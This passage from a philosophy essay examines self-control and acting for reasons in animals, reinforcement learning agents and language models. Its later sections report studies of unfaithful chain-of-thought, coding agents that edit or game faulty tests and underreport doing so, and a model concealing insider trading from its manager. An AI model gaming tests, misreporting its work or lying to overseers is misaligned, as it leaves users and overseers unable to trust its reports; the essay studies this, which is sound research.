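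The best-known hook maker is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In 2002 she bent wire into hooks to lift a small bucket of food, apparently by her own invention. Later work found that wild crows of her species often bend their tools, so she may have been drawing on an inherited habit. Rooks are better evidence for Hegarty because they have also bent wire into hooks in captivity but aren't known to use tools in the wild. Even so, a rook that invents a hook to get food is pursuing what it already most wants. Invention would bear directly on self-control if an animal came up with a new way to *keep itself* from taking something, and the chimpanzees' use of toys is the closest example so far.

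### Could an animal be weak-willed?

We would expect an animal that can control itself to fail sometimes. *Weak-willed Animals?* (2009) examines three accounts of weakness of will and finds that each sets conditions so strong that probably only language users can meet them. On Davidson's account, for example, a chimpanzee that grabs the container after a dozen sweets is weak-willed only if she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to wait. It is hard to see how she could make that judgment without language, or how anyone could tell that she had.

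The paper then treats this as an independent argument for Davidson's thesis that animals without language can't act intentionally, presumably because a creature that acts intentionally must also be able to act against its own better judgement. If the argument works, it also rules out self-control in these animals, even on Koi's undemanding conception, since that requires an intention. The chimpanzees would be waiting without any intention to stick to.

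A cougar that stalks a deer, keeping low and stopping when the deer looks up, seems to be acting intentionally if any animal is. If so, either a cougar can be weak-willed or a creature can have intentions without being capable of weakness of will. The second is quite plausible. A cougar might intend to creep closer, feel the urge to spring too soon, and hold back, without ever judging that creeping is better on the whole. If it sprang too soon, it would fail to do what it intended, but this wouldn't be akrasia as Davidson defines it, because the cougar has no better judgement to act against.

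## What rational self-control would be in an artificial agent

Hunger can tempt a cougar to spring too soon, but it is less obvious what could tempt a machine. To control itself, an artificial agent would need counterparts to Sue's craving and to her assessment that she should refuse, and a way for the assessment to determine what it does despite the craving. Reinforcement learning supplies candidates for all three. An agent trained this way observes the state it is in, chooses an action and receives a number as its reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, which determines what it does in each state. The aim is to receive as much reward as possible over time.

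### Stored values and forward search

Haas explains human temptation partly by competition between model-free and model-based control, and engineers can build either kind of control into an artificial agent. A commuter choosing between a bridge and a tunnel uses model-free control if she takes whichever route has usually been quicker, and model-based control if she works out from a map how long each will take today.

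A model-free agent stores a value for each action in each state. After acting, it moves that value part of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If the bridge has a stored value of 10, today's crossing was worth 4, and the learning rate is 0.1, the stored value falls to 9.4. The new value contains no information about the traffic jam that lowered it. Fuller versions of the rule also count later rewards.

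A model-based agent represents which state each action would lead to and how much reward it would find there. Before acting, it searches through possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest total reward. It usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 now.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* matches these two kinds of control to what psychologists call habitual and goal-directed control. An artificial agent can have both, and Ashton and Franklin (2025) note in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that methods combining the two have long existed. In such an agent, a stored tendency can favour one action while the search favours another.

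### Does searching ahead amount to acting for a reason?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents which search forward with a model are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent represents what its actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be.
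2. Given its goals, facts of this kind count in favour of some actions.
3. The agent uses its representations of these facts to choose what to do.
4. So it acts on the basis of facts that count in favour of its actions, which is to act for reasons.

If the argument works, such an agent represents its reasons and responds to them, but the reasons need not be explicit. The agent scores an action higher because of what the action would lead to, but it need not represent that outcome as counting in favour of the action.

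Dung thinks Butlin has described only goal-directed control. He measures agency on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, which he understands as acting for reasons. An agent can score highly on one and poorly on another, and he places forward search under goal-directedness. He worries that if calculating outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, some processes in the human brain would count as intentional action. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, her motor system may compare the likely results of different movements, but she can neither experience these comparisons nor reflect on them.

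Dung therefore adds two conditions. The agent must have beliefs, which he understands as informational states that it can combine with one another and with different motivations, and can revise in light of evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He holds that these conditions are together sufficient for acting for reasons but leaves open whether they are necessary, so Butlin's agents could still act for reasons in some less sophisticated way.

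The motor system is also an awkward comparison. Its calculations don't count as the person's reasons because they are hidden from the person, who has beliefs and plans. A simple artificial agent has no such higher level. One could conclude either that its search is as much its own as anything in it could be, or that there is nobody there to own a reason, and the example doesn't settle which.

Ashton and Franklin go further than Butlin in one respect, by arguing that even a model-free agent can have intentions. After training, such an agent chooses by looking up the current state in its policy, without predicting anything. They start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. In a model-free agent, a reward for the result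 might stand in for the want, and the history of training for the belief, since the agent came to favour the action because it tended to produce the result. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief".

Ashton and Franklin prefer another of Duff's tests, in which we ask what would make the agent consider its action a failure. Many reinforcement learners store an estimate of the reward to come, so a result that falls short could count as a disappointment. But the estimate is a single number. If a delivery robot expects 10 and gets 4, the shortfall is the same whether the parcel was late or broken, so we can't tell from it which result the robot was aiming at. Ashton and Franklin seem to recognize this, because they end by suggesting that such an agent has intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. But a history of training, like Ana's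 history of lost wages, explains only how a tendency arose. To find out whether Ana's tendency still responds to her reasons, we had to ask what she would do about a bakery or a card game.

### Three agents that wait

The same kind of test distinguishes three imaginary agents, none of which can explain its choices. Each can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, waiting is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, so it is the better choice.

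Agent A learned to wait by model-free training and has no contrary tendency. Agent B learned its stored values in an environment that never rewarded waiting, so it has a strong tendency to take rather than wait. Its engineers have added a fixed block that stops it from taking. Agent C has the same stored tendency as B but no block. It searches forward, and when the result conflicts with the tendency, it acts on the result.

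All three wait. Now cut the later reward from 3 to 0.5, which makes waiting worth only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405.

| | Tendency to take | What makes it wait | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | None | A high stored value for waiting | Still waits |
| **Agent B** | Strong | A fixed block on taking | Still waits |
| **Agent C** | Strong | A search that overrides the tendency | Takes |

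A keeps waiting until someone retrains it. If retraining moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards the new figure after each wait, the value drops below 1 after twelve waits. B keeps waiting until its engineers remove the block or retrain it without one. C takes the immediate reward on the next occasion, provided its model includes the new reward. If nobody has updated the model, C will wait for a reward of 3 that no longer exists.

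A doesn't exercise self-control, since it has nothing to overcome. It is like the version of Sue whose cough has made cigarettes unappealing. B acts against a contrary tendency, but the block that holds it back operates whether or not waiting is worthwhile. If B controls itself at all, its self-control is non-rational. The engineers may have had an excellent reason for the block, but they chose it, not B. The student who puts her alarm clock across the room also relies on a device that doesn't respond to her reasons, but she chose it herself. C resists the same tendency because of what waiting will bring, and stops resisting when waiting no longer brings enough. In this limited sense, it has rational self-control without any stated reason.

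A finer test would rule out the possibility that C takes the smaller reward only because its override has broken down. Waiting is better whenever the later reward exceeds 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23, so C should wait if the later reward is 1.3 and take the smaller reward if the later one is 1.2. If its override were broken, C would take the smaller reward in both cases.

The example doesn't rule out model-free control that is sensitive to reasons. Suppose a light had shown the size of the later reward throughout A's training, green for 3 and red for 0.5. A could then have learned to wait on green and take on red, and it would respond to the cut at once without searching ahead. But A has no way to respond to changes that its training didn't cover. C can respond to any size of reward that its model can represent, but it would do no better than A if the reward turned out to be poisonous and its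 model couldn't represent poison.

Adding verbal explanations to any of these agents would not change its self-control. Engineers could give B a component that prints "I am waiting because three is more than one", but B would still print it when the reward was 0.5.

### What C may lack

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has roughly the same structure as C. A trained network suggests promising moves, and a search through possible continuations can lead the program to play a different one. It seems more natural to say that the search corrects a first guess than that AlphaZero resists the temptation to capture a pawn, because the guess and the search both serve the single goal of winning the game.

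C's stored tendency is an out-of-date estimate of the same rewards that its search calculates, so its conflict may be no more than a mismatch between two estimates. Sue, by contrast, wants both the pleasure of a cigarette and healthy lungs, and she may still want the cigarette after refusing it. But this contrast depends on what human temptation is. On Haas's model, a person's craving also reflects stored values that compete with a calculation of consequences. If that is right, people differ from C in how many things they value and how their temptations feel, but the conflict has the same basic form.

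C is also free of a kind of temptation that Holton thinks is common in people, in which their judgement about which option is better changes. C discounts in a way that keeps the relative value of two rewards the same however near they are. Ten steps earlier, both are worth about a third as much, and the later one is still worth 2.43 times the sooner one. C therefore does not need resolutions to keep it from changing its mind as the smaller reward approaches.

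It is harder to say whether C makes a judgement. Its search assigns a higher value to waiting and takes into account everything that C can represent as mattering, but that is only the size and timing of one reward. If a better judgement must consist of beliefs in Dung's sense, C would need to be able to combine its information about the reward with other information and other goals, and the description of C doesn't guarantee that it can.

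It is also doubtful whether B and C control themselves. Engineers built both B's block and C's search, so their having built the block doesn't by itself make it less B's own than the search is C's. Ashton and Franklin discuss a real counterpart of the block called a shield, which stops a reinforcement learner from taking certain actions and often uses a model of the world to decide which. Engineers usually treat a shield as separate from the agent, but Ashton and Franklin say that one could regard it as a second cognitive system inside the agent. Whether the agent controls itself would then depend on where one draws its boundary. C has a slightly stronger claim to self-control, because its search works from the rewards that C pursues, whereas B's block would stay in place whatever B pursued. Still, C doesn't have a self in Henden's sense, because it has no values that it endorses and could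 defend.

C, at least, could fail in a way that mechanically resembles akrasia. If its search ran too slowly, its stored tendency might make it take the smaller reward just after the search had rated waiting higher. Whether this would be akrasia itself depends on whether the rating was a judgement and whether C took the reward freely.

### Could an optimiser respond to a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, would deny that C responds to norms, and would say the same of language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. On Sarma's account, a system that responds to norms must have some boundaries that it will not trade away for any amount of something else. When it is about to cross one, it must also be able to stop because going on is impermissible, without first comparing how much each option is worth.

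Sarma argues that a system trained by optimisation can neither hold a value that it won't trade away nor halt at a boundary. Training by reward puts every value on a single scale. If accuracy contributes 100 points and pleasing the user contributes 10, the system will keep to the truth, but it will give up the truth once pleasing the user contributes 101. And since the system always goes for the highest score, it responds to a boundary by moving on to the next-best option rather than halting. Sarma concludes that further training or scale cannot help.

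Sarma's argument reverses the four-step argument for explicit reasons. Sarma holds that the mechanism that stops the agent must not work by inference, because it would then rely on the very capacity it has to check and would need a further monitor, and so on. Sarma compares it to the way people snatch a hand from a hot stove. On this view, agent B would seem closer than C to responding to a norm, because B's block interrupts it without any bargaining. Sarma would reply that a block is an external rule, whereas a system that responds to a norm recognises the principle behind it, even in situations that nobody foresaw. But then the mechanism has to recognise a principle in an unfamiliar case without inference, which the stove reflex doesn't do. The regress also fails to show that the mechanism must be non-inferential, because a non-inferential mechanism can break down too, and so would also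 need a monitor if every fallible monitor needs one.

Sarma's key premise is that these systems are "constitutive" optimisers, meaning that maximising an objective function determines everything they do. Agent A shows why this is doubtful. Training shaped A by maximising reward, but when the reward changes, A keeps waiting and earns less than it could, because it is acting on the tendencies it learned in training. Sarma makes the same point about people: evolution selected our ancestors for fitness, yet we act on the tendencies it gave us and don't maximise fitness from moment to moment. A language model after training also has fixed weights, which it uses to produce text piece by piece. If being produced by optimisation were enough to make it an optimiser, people would be optimisers too.

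A trained system can refuse some trade-offs even if, as Sarma could still argue, it always picks whatever scores highest. If it gets 100 points for accuracy and can never get more than 50 for pleasing the user, it will never sacrifice accuracy to please the user. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference rather than a real boundary, but either one would lead to the same choice among any options the system could face.

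The failures Sarma cites don't alone show that language models lack a capacity to stop themselves that people have. Language models flatter users and give in to prompts designed to get round their refusals, and Sarma takes this to show that they have no real boundaries. People also flatter and give in under pressure, but Sarma says that they have the capacity to stop and failed to use it. The argument for treating the two cases differently therefore depends entirely on the premise about optimisation.

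Work on human decisions suggests that the argument may also apply to people. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might end up with grapes by mistake, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it can only choose cheese. It can't learn to choose otherwise, because its learning serves the reward function. Sripada infers that such agents are not truly morally responsible for what they do, and that neither are we if we are reinforcement learners, which he calls an open empirical question. He lists the expected value of control among reinforcement learning models, and on his own account this estimate selects Sally's way of resisting the pie. If people resist temptation by weighing benefit against effort, human self-control doesn't meet Sarma's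 second condition either.

Sripada's conclusion concerns responsibility, and an agent might control itself without being responsible. The cheese-lover, for example, could hold out for a large cheese when a small one is within reach. Most self-control also doesn't need a boundary that nothing could outweigh. Sally, for example, would be foolish to keep to her diet after her doctor withdrew it. Even if Sarma were right about moral boundaries, C could still be sensitive to the fact that waiting brings a larger reward.

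### Commitment under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test for commitment based on how an agent responds when its limits change, which doesn't require finding beliefs or desires inside a machine. An agent has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits tighten or relax, changing its strategy where necessary. For example, if its memory shrinks, it finds a method that needs less memory. Fleig-Goldstein claims that an agent is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity towards it.

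Commitment comes in degrees on this view. One vegan eats meat when she is hungry and nothing else is available. Another does so only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die than eat meat. Measuring a commitment means making the goal harder to reach and recording what makes the agent give in. One agent is more committed than another if it withstands everything the other withstands and at least one thing the other doesn't. If one agent gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment, they can't be ranked.

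He applies this to trained animals and machines. A dog trained not to steal food from the table usually gives in once the temptation grows or the owner leaves, but some dogs hold out longer. He credits those dogs with a stronger commitment, even though rewards and punishments produced it. He says the same of language models, citing cases in which a user contradicted correct arithmetic and a newer model kept its answer where an older one had abandoned it.

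C, as described, has only one way to resist, and Fleig-Goldstein's account can explain another. Suppose C's search will soon reach only one step ahead. It will then find a reward of 1 for taking and nothing for waiting, so it will take. An agent with more of the capacity he describes would prepare for this while it could still search far enough. It might give up 0.2 of its reward to disable the option of taking, leaving it with 2.43 − 0.2 = 2.23. This is the "sophisticated choice" of Odysseus, made by an agent that represents its own limits.

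The claim that the capacity is *sufficient* for commitment is less secure. B still waits if the immediate reward rises from 1 to 100. Fleig-Goldstein says that an agent that never does a certain act, however much the pressure rises, has an unbounded capacity to avoid it. By that standard B is perfectly committed to waiting. Elsewhere he says that holding steady counts only if the agent had to compensate for the added difficulty. B then isn't committed at all, because its block makes 100 no harder to refuse than 1. The stricter standard better fits his aim of distinguishing commitment from mere robustness. It also implies that one can't identify commitment just by watching an agent succeed.

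Even the stricter standard leaves out part of what makes self-control rational. Fleig-Goldstein's tests change how hard it is to reach a goal, while the cut from 3 to 0.5 changes whether the goal is worth reaching. Bruce might find one way after another to master his fear during the break-in, and so show great commitment to a plan he judges worse. An agent with rational self-control has to keep waiting when it gets harder and stop when it is no longer worthwhile, and a machine could pass either test while failing the other.

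Fleig-Goldstein accepts that, on his view, very simple things can have weak commitments. He would call a toaster committed to toasting if it fetched bread when it had none and ordered more when the bread box was empty, though he denies that it would be responsible for anything. Readers who find this absurd may prefer to claim only that commitment requires the capacity, which is enough for the example of C's shortened search.

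### Degrees of agency

Sarma thinks that a system either responds to norms or is an instrument. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton reject both a single dividing line and a single scale of agency. They describe seven capacities that systems can have to different extents: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of these to a small extent. Regulating oneself in light of norms is a further capacity, found in more sophisticated agents.

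On this view, C has a fuller profile than A or B because it represents the results of its actions and compares their expected values. But a full profile is not the same as self-control, since a machine could plan very well and have no tendency that conflicted with its plans. To find out whether it could control itself, one would have to look at how its capacities interact when they conflict, as well as how developed each one is.

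Chai and Railton think the control of artificial agents should include the agents' self-control, guided by ethical and epistemic principles, because the humans in charge may be malicious. Discussions of control usually focus on keeping humans in charge. Chai and Railton compare such self-control to that of children, who from the age of three or four begin to resist adults' requests that seem to them harmful or unfair. They also doubt that anyone could write the necessary competence down as rules. Designers might supply the principles, but an agent would have to learn to apply them through practice. Such an agent would resemble Railton's fluent agents, who respond to reasons without stopping to deliberate. This suggests that an artificial agent could be sensitive to many more considerations than it could state.

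One objection is that present systems have no unified self that could hold itself to a principle. Chai and Railton agree that chatbots lack one, but reply that corporations do too and still pursue goals, follow or break norms, and respond to penalties. A corporation can outlive all its members and own property that belongs to none of them, so its agency isn't just the sum of theirs.

The argument rests mostly on this comparison, which supports less than they need. A corporation has no single mind, but its employees have minds. When it keeps to a contract at some cost, an employee has read the contract, seen that a tempting deal would breach it, and told the others to stop. A fine changes the company's behaviour because people in it care about losing money. The company's agency isn't reducible to theirs, but it doesn't follow that the company could respond to norms without them. The comparison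 does show that only part of an agent needs to recognise a norm. In an artificial agent, one component might recognise that an action would break a promise and stop the others from taking it. C's search could be such a component only if its model represented promises as well as rewards.

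## Testing artificial agents that do not state their reasons

Agents A, B and C were easy to tell apart because their descriptions included how they worked. With a real system, people usually see only what it does and, if it is a language model, what it writes. A language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies now train many language models to write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or act, and readers naturally take this text for the model's reasons.

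Suppose a coding agent built on such a model has to make a program pass a set of tests. One test keeps failing, and the agent could get rid of the failure by deleting the test. It leaves the test alone. At least three situations fit what it did:

- It writes nothing about why.
- It writes "The user relies on this test." But it would have left the test alone even if the user had called it worthless, because its training makes it avoid deleting any file with "test" in the name.
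- It writes the same sentence, and the sentence is true. If the user had called the test worthless, the agent would have deleted it.

Reading an agent's stated reason doesn't show whether that reason led to its choice. The silent agent could be avoiding file names or responding to what the user needs. The same problem arose when Sue refused a cigarette of the wrong brand and said "my lungs," since she may have refused it because of the brand. But researchers can rerun a machine's choice with one thing changed, which they can't do with Sue's.

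### How often written reasoning leaves out what mattered

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations never mentioned them. The study was done before companies began training models specifically to write long reasoning.

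Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models that do write long reasoning, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the method to 12 models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young counted the hint as having influenced the model if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate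 varied little with model size but a great deal with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had given the same answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A different judging method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For hints about a professor, the same method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because reasoning can mention a professor without relying on her. Some switches may also have happened by chance, since any added text can change a close decision, and counting those as influence would make the reasoning look less faithful than it is.

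Young also found that keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the models were told to give exactly one answer, so the final text often had no explanation where the hint could appear.

Even if a model mentions a hint, the rest of its reasoning may not have produced its answer. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also reports, tested this by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The effect on Claude models' answers varied a lot from task to task. Millière and Buckner (2026) add in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the logical validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. Some models do better after training on nonsensical chains.

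Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, concludes that "reasoning" describes the format of a model's output and not a logical process behind it. On his account, a model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given the text so far, and what looks like logic is a regularity in that rule. This correctly describes the model's inputs and outputs but does not settle how the model gets from one to the other. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to trace a variable through a chain of assignments in a small program, regardless of the variable's name or value. That procedure is at least close to the built-in rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count as inference, though it would not meet Boghossian's taking condition.

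When an agent's text is unfaithful, people can't rely on it to explain the agent's action, but the action may still have been sensitive to reasons. The coding agent that avoids file names and writes about the user is insensitive to the user's needs, but another agent could respond to those needs while writing something irrelevant.

### What a system contains, uses and can assess

Eno Agolli's paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* explains how an agent could respond well to information that never reaches its verdict on itself. Agolli distinguishes three things:

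1. the information a system *contains*, which someone examining its internal states could in principle recover;
2. the information it *uses* in keeping or abandoning its conclusions;
3. the information *available to its self-assessment*, which shapes its judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

Models seem to contain more information than they use when assessing their own answers. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a "probe", a simple program that reads a model's internal states, to detect whether the model's answer was correct. For one model on one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. But a model may not use all the information it contains, since Orgad and colleagues also found that a model could encode the right answer and consistently give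 a wrong one.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this to models' confidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave each model 1,000 questions with four answer choices and measured its confidence as the adjusted probability it gave its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option of not answering, and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

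They then intervened in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its average internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions with its activity on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while it processed 500 new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the new questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

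This is good evidence that an internal state can control whether a model declines to answer, even when the model states no reasons. Most of the models could write little more than a digit. It is weaker evidence that the state is only confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in declining. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a tendency to decline, and adding more of that tendency would be expected to make the model decline more often.

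Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when a model would decline, even after controlling for the probabilities. So in this setting, what a model can report has some connection to what drives its behaviour. Other evidence suggests that the connection is unreliable. Agolli cites a study by Jack Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal states and asked the model about those states. Even under the best conditions, the most capable models answered successfully in only about 20% of trials.

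Agolli calls an agent "dissociated" if it uses a signal of whether its reasoning was sound to decide which challenged conclusions to keep, but its self-assessment has neither that signal nor any record of how reliable these decisions have been. Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system is dissociated. The studies mostly measure whether answers are correct rather than whether the reasoning was sound, and bad reasoning can reach a correct answer.

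### A thousand warnings

Suppose an agent examines a software library and correctly infers that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to an error. In its self-assessment, the agent accepts the warning and judges its conclusion unjustified, yet it still believes the library has the flaw. The agent is therefore epistemically akratic, meaning that it believes something while also believing that it isn't justified in doing so.

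Agolli tests whether an agent should drop a conclusion that has drawn a warning, using an invented set of 1,000 such conclusions. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion earns 1 point, keeping a badly reasoned one loses 1, and dropping either kind scores 0.

An agent with no further information should drop every conclusion, which scores 0, because keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. An agent might also have an internal signal that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded conclusions and scores 50.

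The self-assessment can't see the signal, but it has a cue of its own, such as a favourable result from a fallible check. The cases divide up as follows:

| What is present | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Does the agent keep them? | Does its self-assessment approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and cue | 38 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Cue only | 2 | 19 | No | Yes |
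| Neither | 3 | 836 | No | No |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, approving 40 well-founded conclusions and rejecting 880 ill-founded ones. But if the designers give it a veto over what the agent keeps, the veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the signal is present without the cue. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, so the agent's score falls from 50 to 37. It does badly in these cases because of how they are selected. The agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects only when the signal is present, which is mostly when the reasoning was good.

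The adverse verdicts are still useful. Suppose the agent also has to report the conclusions it keeps, scored in the same way, and can check any of them first for a deduction of 0.2 points each. Checking catches every bad conclusion. Checking the 101 disputed conclusions yields 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, compared with 13 for reporting them unchecked. Checking the 39 that the self-assessment approves would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. So the agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions but checks them before reporting them.

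Agolli uses an example to argue that the conflict itself doesn't show which side to correct. An auditing agent concludes that someone paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, so the agent's self-assessment is right to reject the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. From outside, this conflict looks just like that of the agent with the security flaw, but here the agent should drop its conclusion.

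### From belief to action

The example is about belief. Agolli mentions Arpaly's cases about action, such as Emily's, as a precedent, but they differ from it in ways that matter for self-control.

The same arithmetic applies to actions. Suppose a coding agent is inclined to make 1,000 changes to a program despite warnings, and "well-founded" in the table now means "worth making". Forcing the agent to follow its own assessment would prevent 57 good changes and 44 bad ones. Whether that is a loss depends on the stakes, which tend to be more unequal for actions than for beliefs. The agent should follow its assessment if a bad change does more than about 1.3 times (57 ÷ 44) as much harm as a good change does good. An agent that could delete a hospital's records should probably follow it. Agolli similarly allows that an adverse assessment can justify delaying an irreversible action even when it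 doesn't justify dropping the belief.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. Dropping a conclusion scored 0 in the example, but an agent that refrains from repairing a security flaw leaves the flaw open. Acting can be the better choice in such cases, so caution in action is not always safer.

The agent that goes ahead against its assessment may be responding to good reasons, but it isn't controlling itself, any more than Emily is. The veto is the closest thing to self-control in the example, because it brings the agent's action into line with its verdict. Applied to action, then, Agolli's result is that self-control can make an agent do worse even if its judgement is generally reliable. This isn't a case of self-control without explicit reasons. The result also means that someone who sees an agent act against its own stated verdict can't yet call this a defect, because the tendency that won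 may have been based on better information than the verdict was.

### Impatience and cheating

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried to measure something like self-control in language models directly. They gave seven models the Kirby questionnaire, which consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. It estimates a number *k*, the rate at which a delayed reward loses value, usually with this formula:

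value today = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × days of delay)

If *k* is 0.006, $30 in a week is worth about $28.80 today, but if *k* is 0.25, it is worth only about $10.90. A person with the higher *k* would therefore take $11 today instead. Studies of people link a high *k* to heroin use, and some criminologists treat a preference for immediate reward as the core of low self-control.

The models were very patient at first, with typical values of *k* between 0.0003 and 0.006. Telling a model in a new conversation that it was under pressure raised *k* 2.8-fold. The same sentence raised it 12.6-fold when it came as a follow-up, after the model had answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. In a pilot, one model chose the later reward every time, explaining that an AI has no financial need. After the follow-up, it chose the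 immediate reward on 21 of the 27 items.

These results concern impatience, and perhaps only the impatience a model expresses when it seems to fit the conversation. Ozer and Nti call *k* an analogue of impulsivity, not a measure of self-control. Someone who takes $11 today may simply think it the better choice, like the people who waited less time for food than chimpanzees did. To test self-control, researchers would need to have the model decide to wait and then offer it the smaller reward, and the offer would have to affect what the model does next. The models in this study received nothing whichever option they chose.

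The second part of the study comes closer. Five models acted as coding agents on 20 small tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to ignore punctuation when checking whether a phrase reads the same backwards, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said they would accept the work when all tests passed. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one.

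Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. When these three cheated, they noted the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but explained it clearly in their reports only 27% of the time. Adding repeated failure or a threat of shutdown seemed to increase cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

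An agent can notice a conflict between the tests and the specification without judging that it should follow the specification. Some agents decided that the tests were "the source of truth", which makes them more like people who have persuaded themselves that what they are doing is right than like Toad, who reaches for a cookie while judging that he shouldn't. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the specification took priority, no agent cheated in 280 further attempts, which included attempts by two more models that had also cheated before. If the agents had been judging that they should follow the specification and then giving in to the temptation to pass the tests, we would expect at least a few to keep giving in. However, the instruction also told them that reporting the conflict was acceptable, so it may have removed the temptation as well as settling which took priority.

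The best candidates for akrasia are the attempts in which an agent described its approach as a hack or cheating in its reasoning and then went ahead. The researchers found this in 161 of 467 cheating attempts across five models. Even in these cases, calling an approach a hack is weaker than judging that, all things considered, one shouldn't use it.

### Evidence that could stand in for stated reasons

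If a model's words are unreliable, one can change its reasons and see whether its choice changes, as in cutting agent C's later reward. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this test to lying. Two models played Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares on a secret tip. When someone asks whether it had non-public information before the trade, Alpha can conceal the tip by answering no. In some versions, Alpha's manager Amy already knew about the tip, so lying to her would be pointless. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other than when she did. This suggests that the preference partly depended on whether the lie could work.

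The average does not show that the effect of Amy's ignorance depended on how the question was framed. Her ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 59 and 25 points when the framing was positive, but by only 8 points and 1 point when it was negative. A liar has a reason to lie if Amy can be misled, but the wording of the question gives no such reason. A good test therefore also changes things that aren't reasons, like the paint on Ben's betting shop. Højer suggests measuring this by rewording a prompt without changing its logic and seeing how far the model's probabilities move. If rewording lowers an agent's chance of refusing a shortcut from 80% to 55%, 25 points of its restraint depend on wording.

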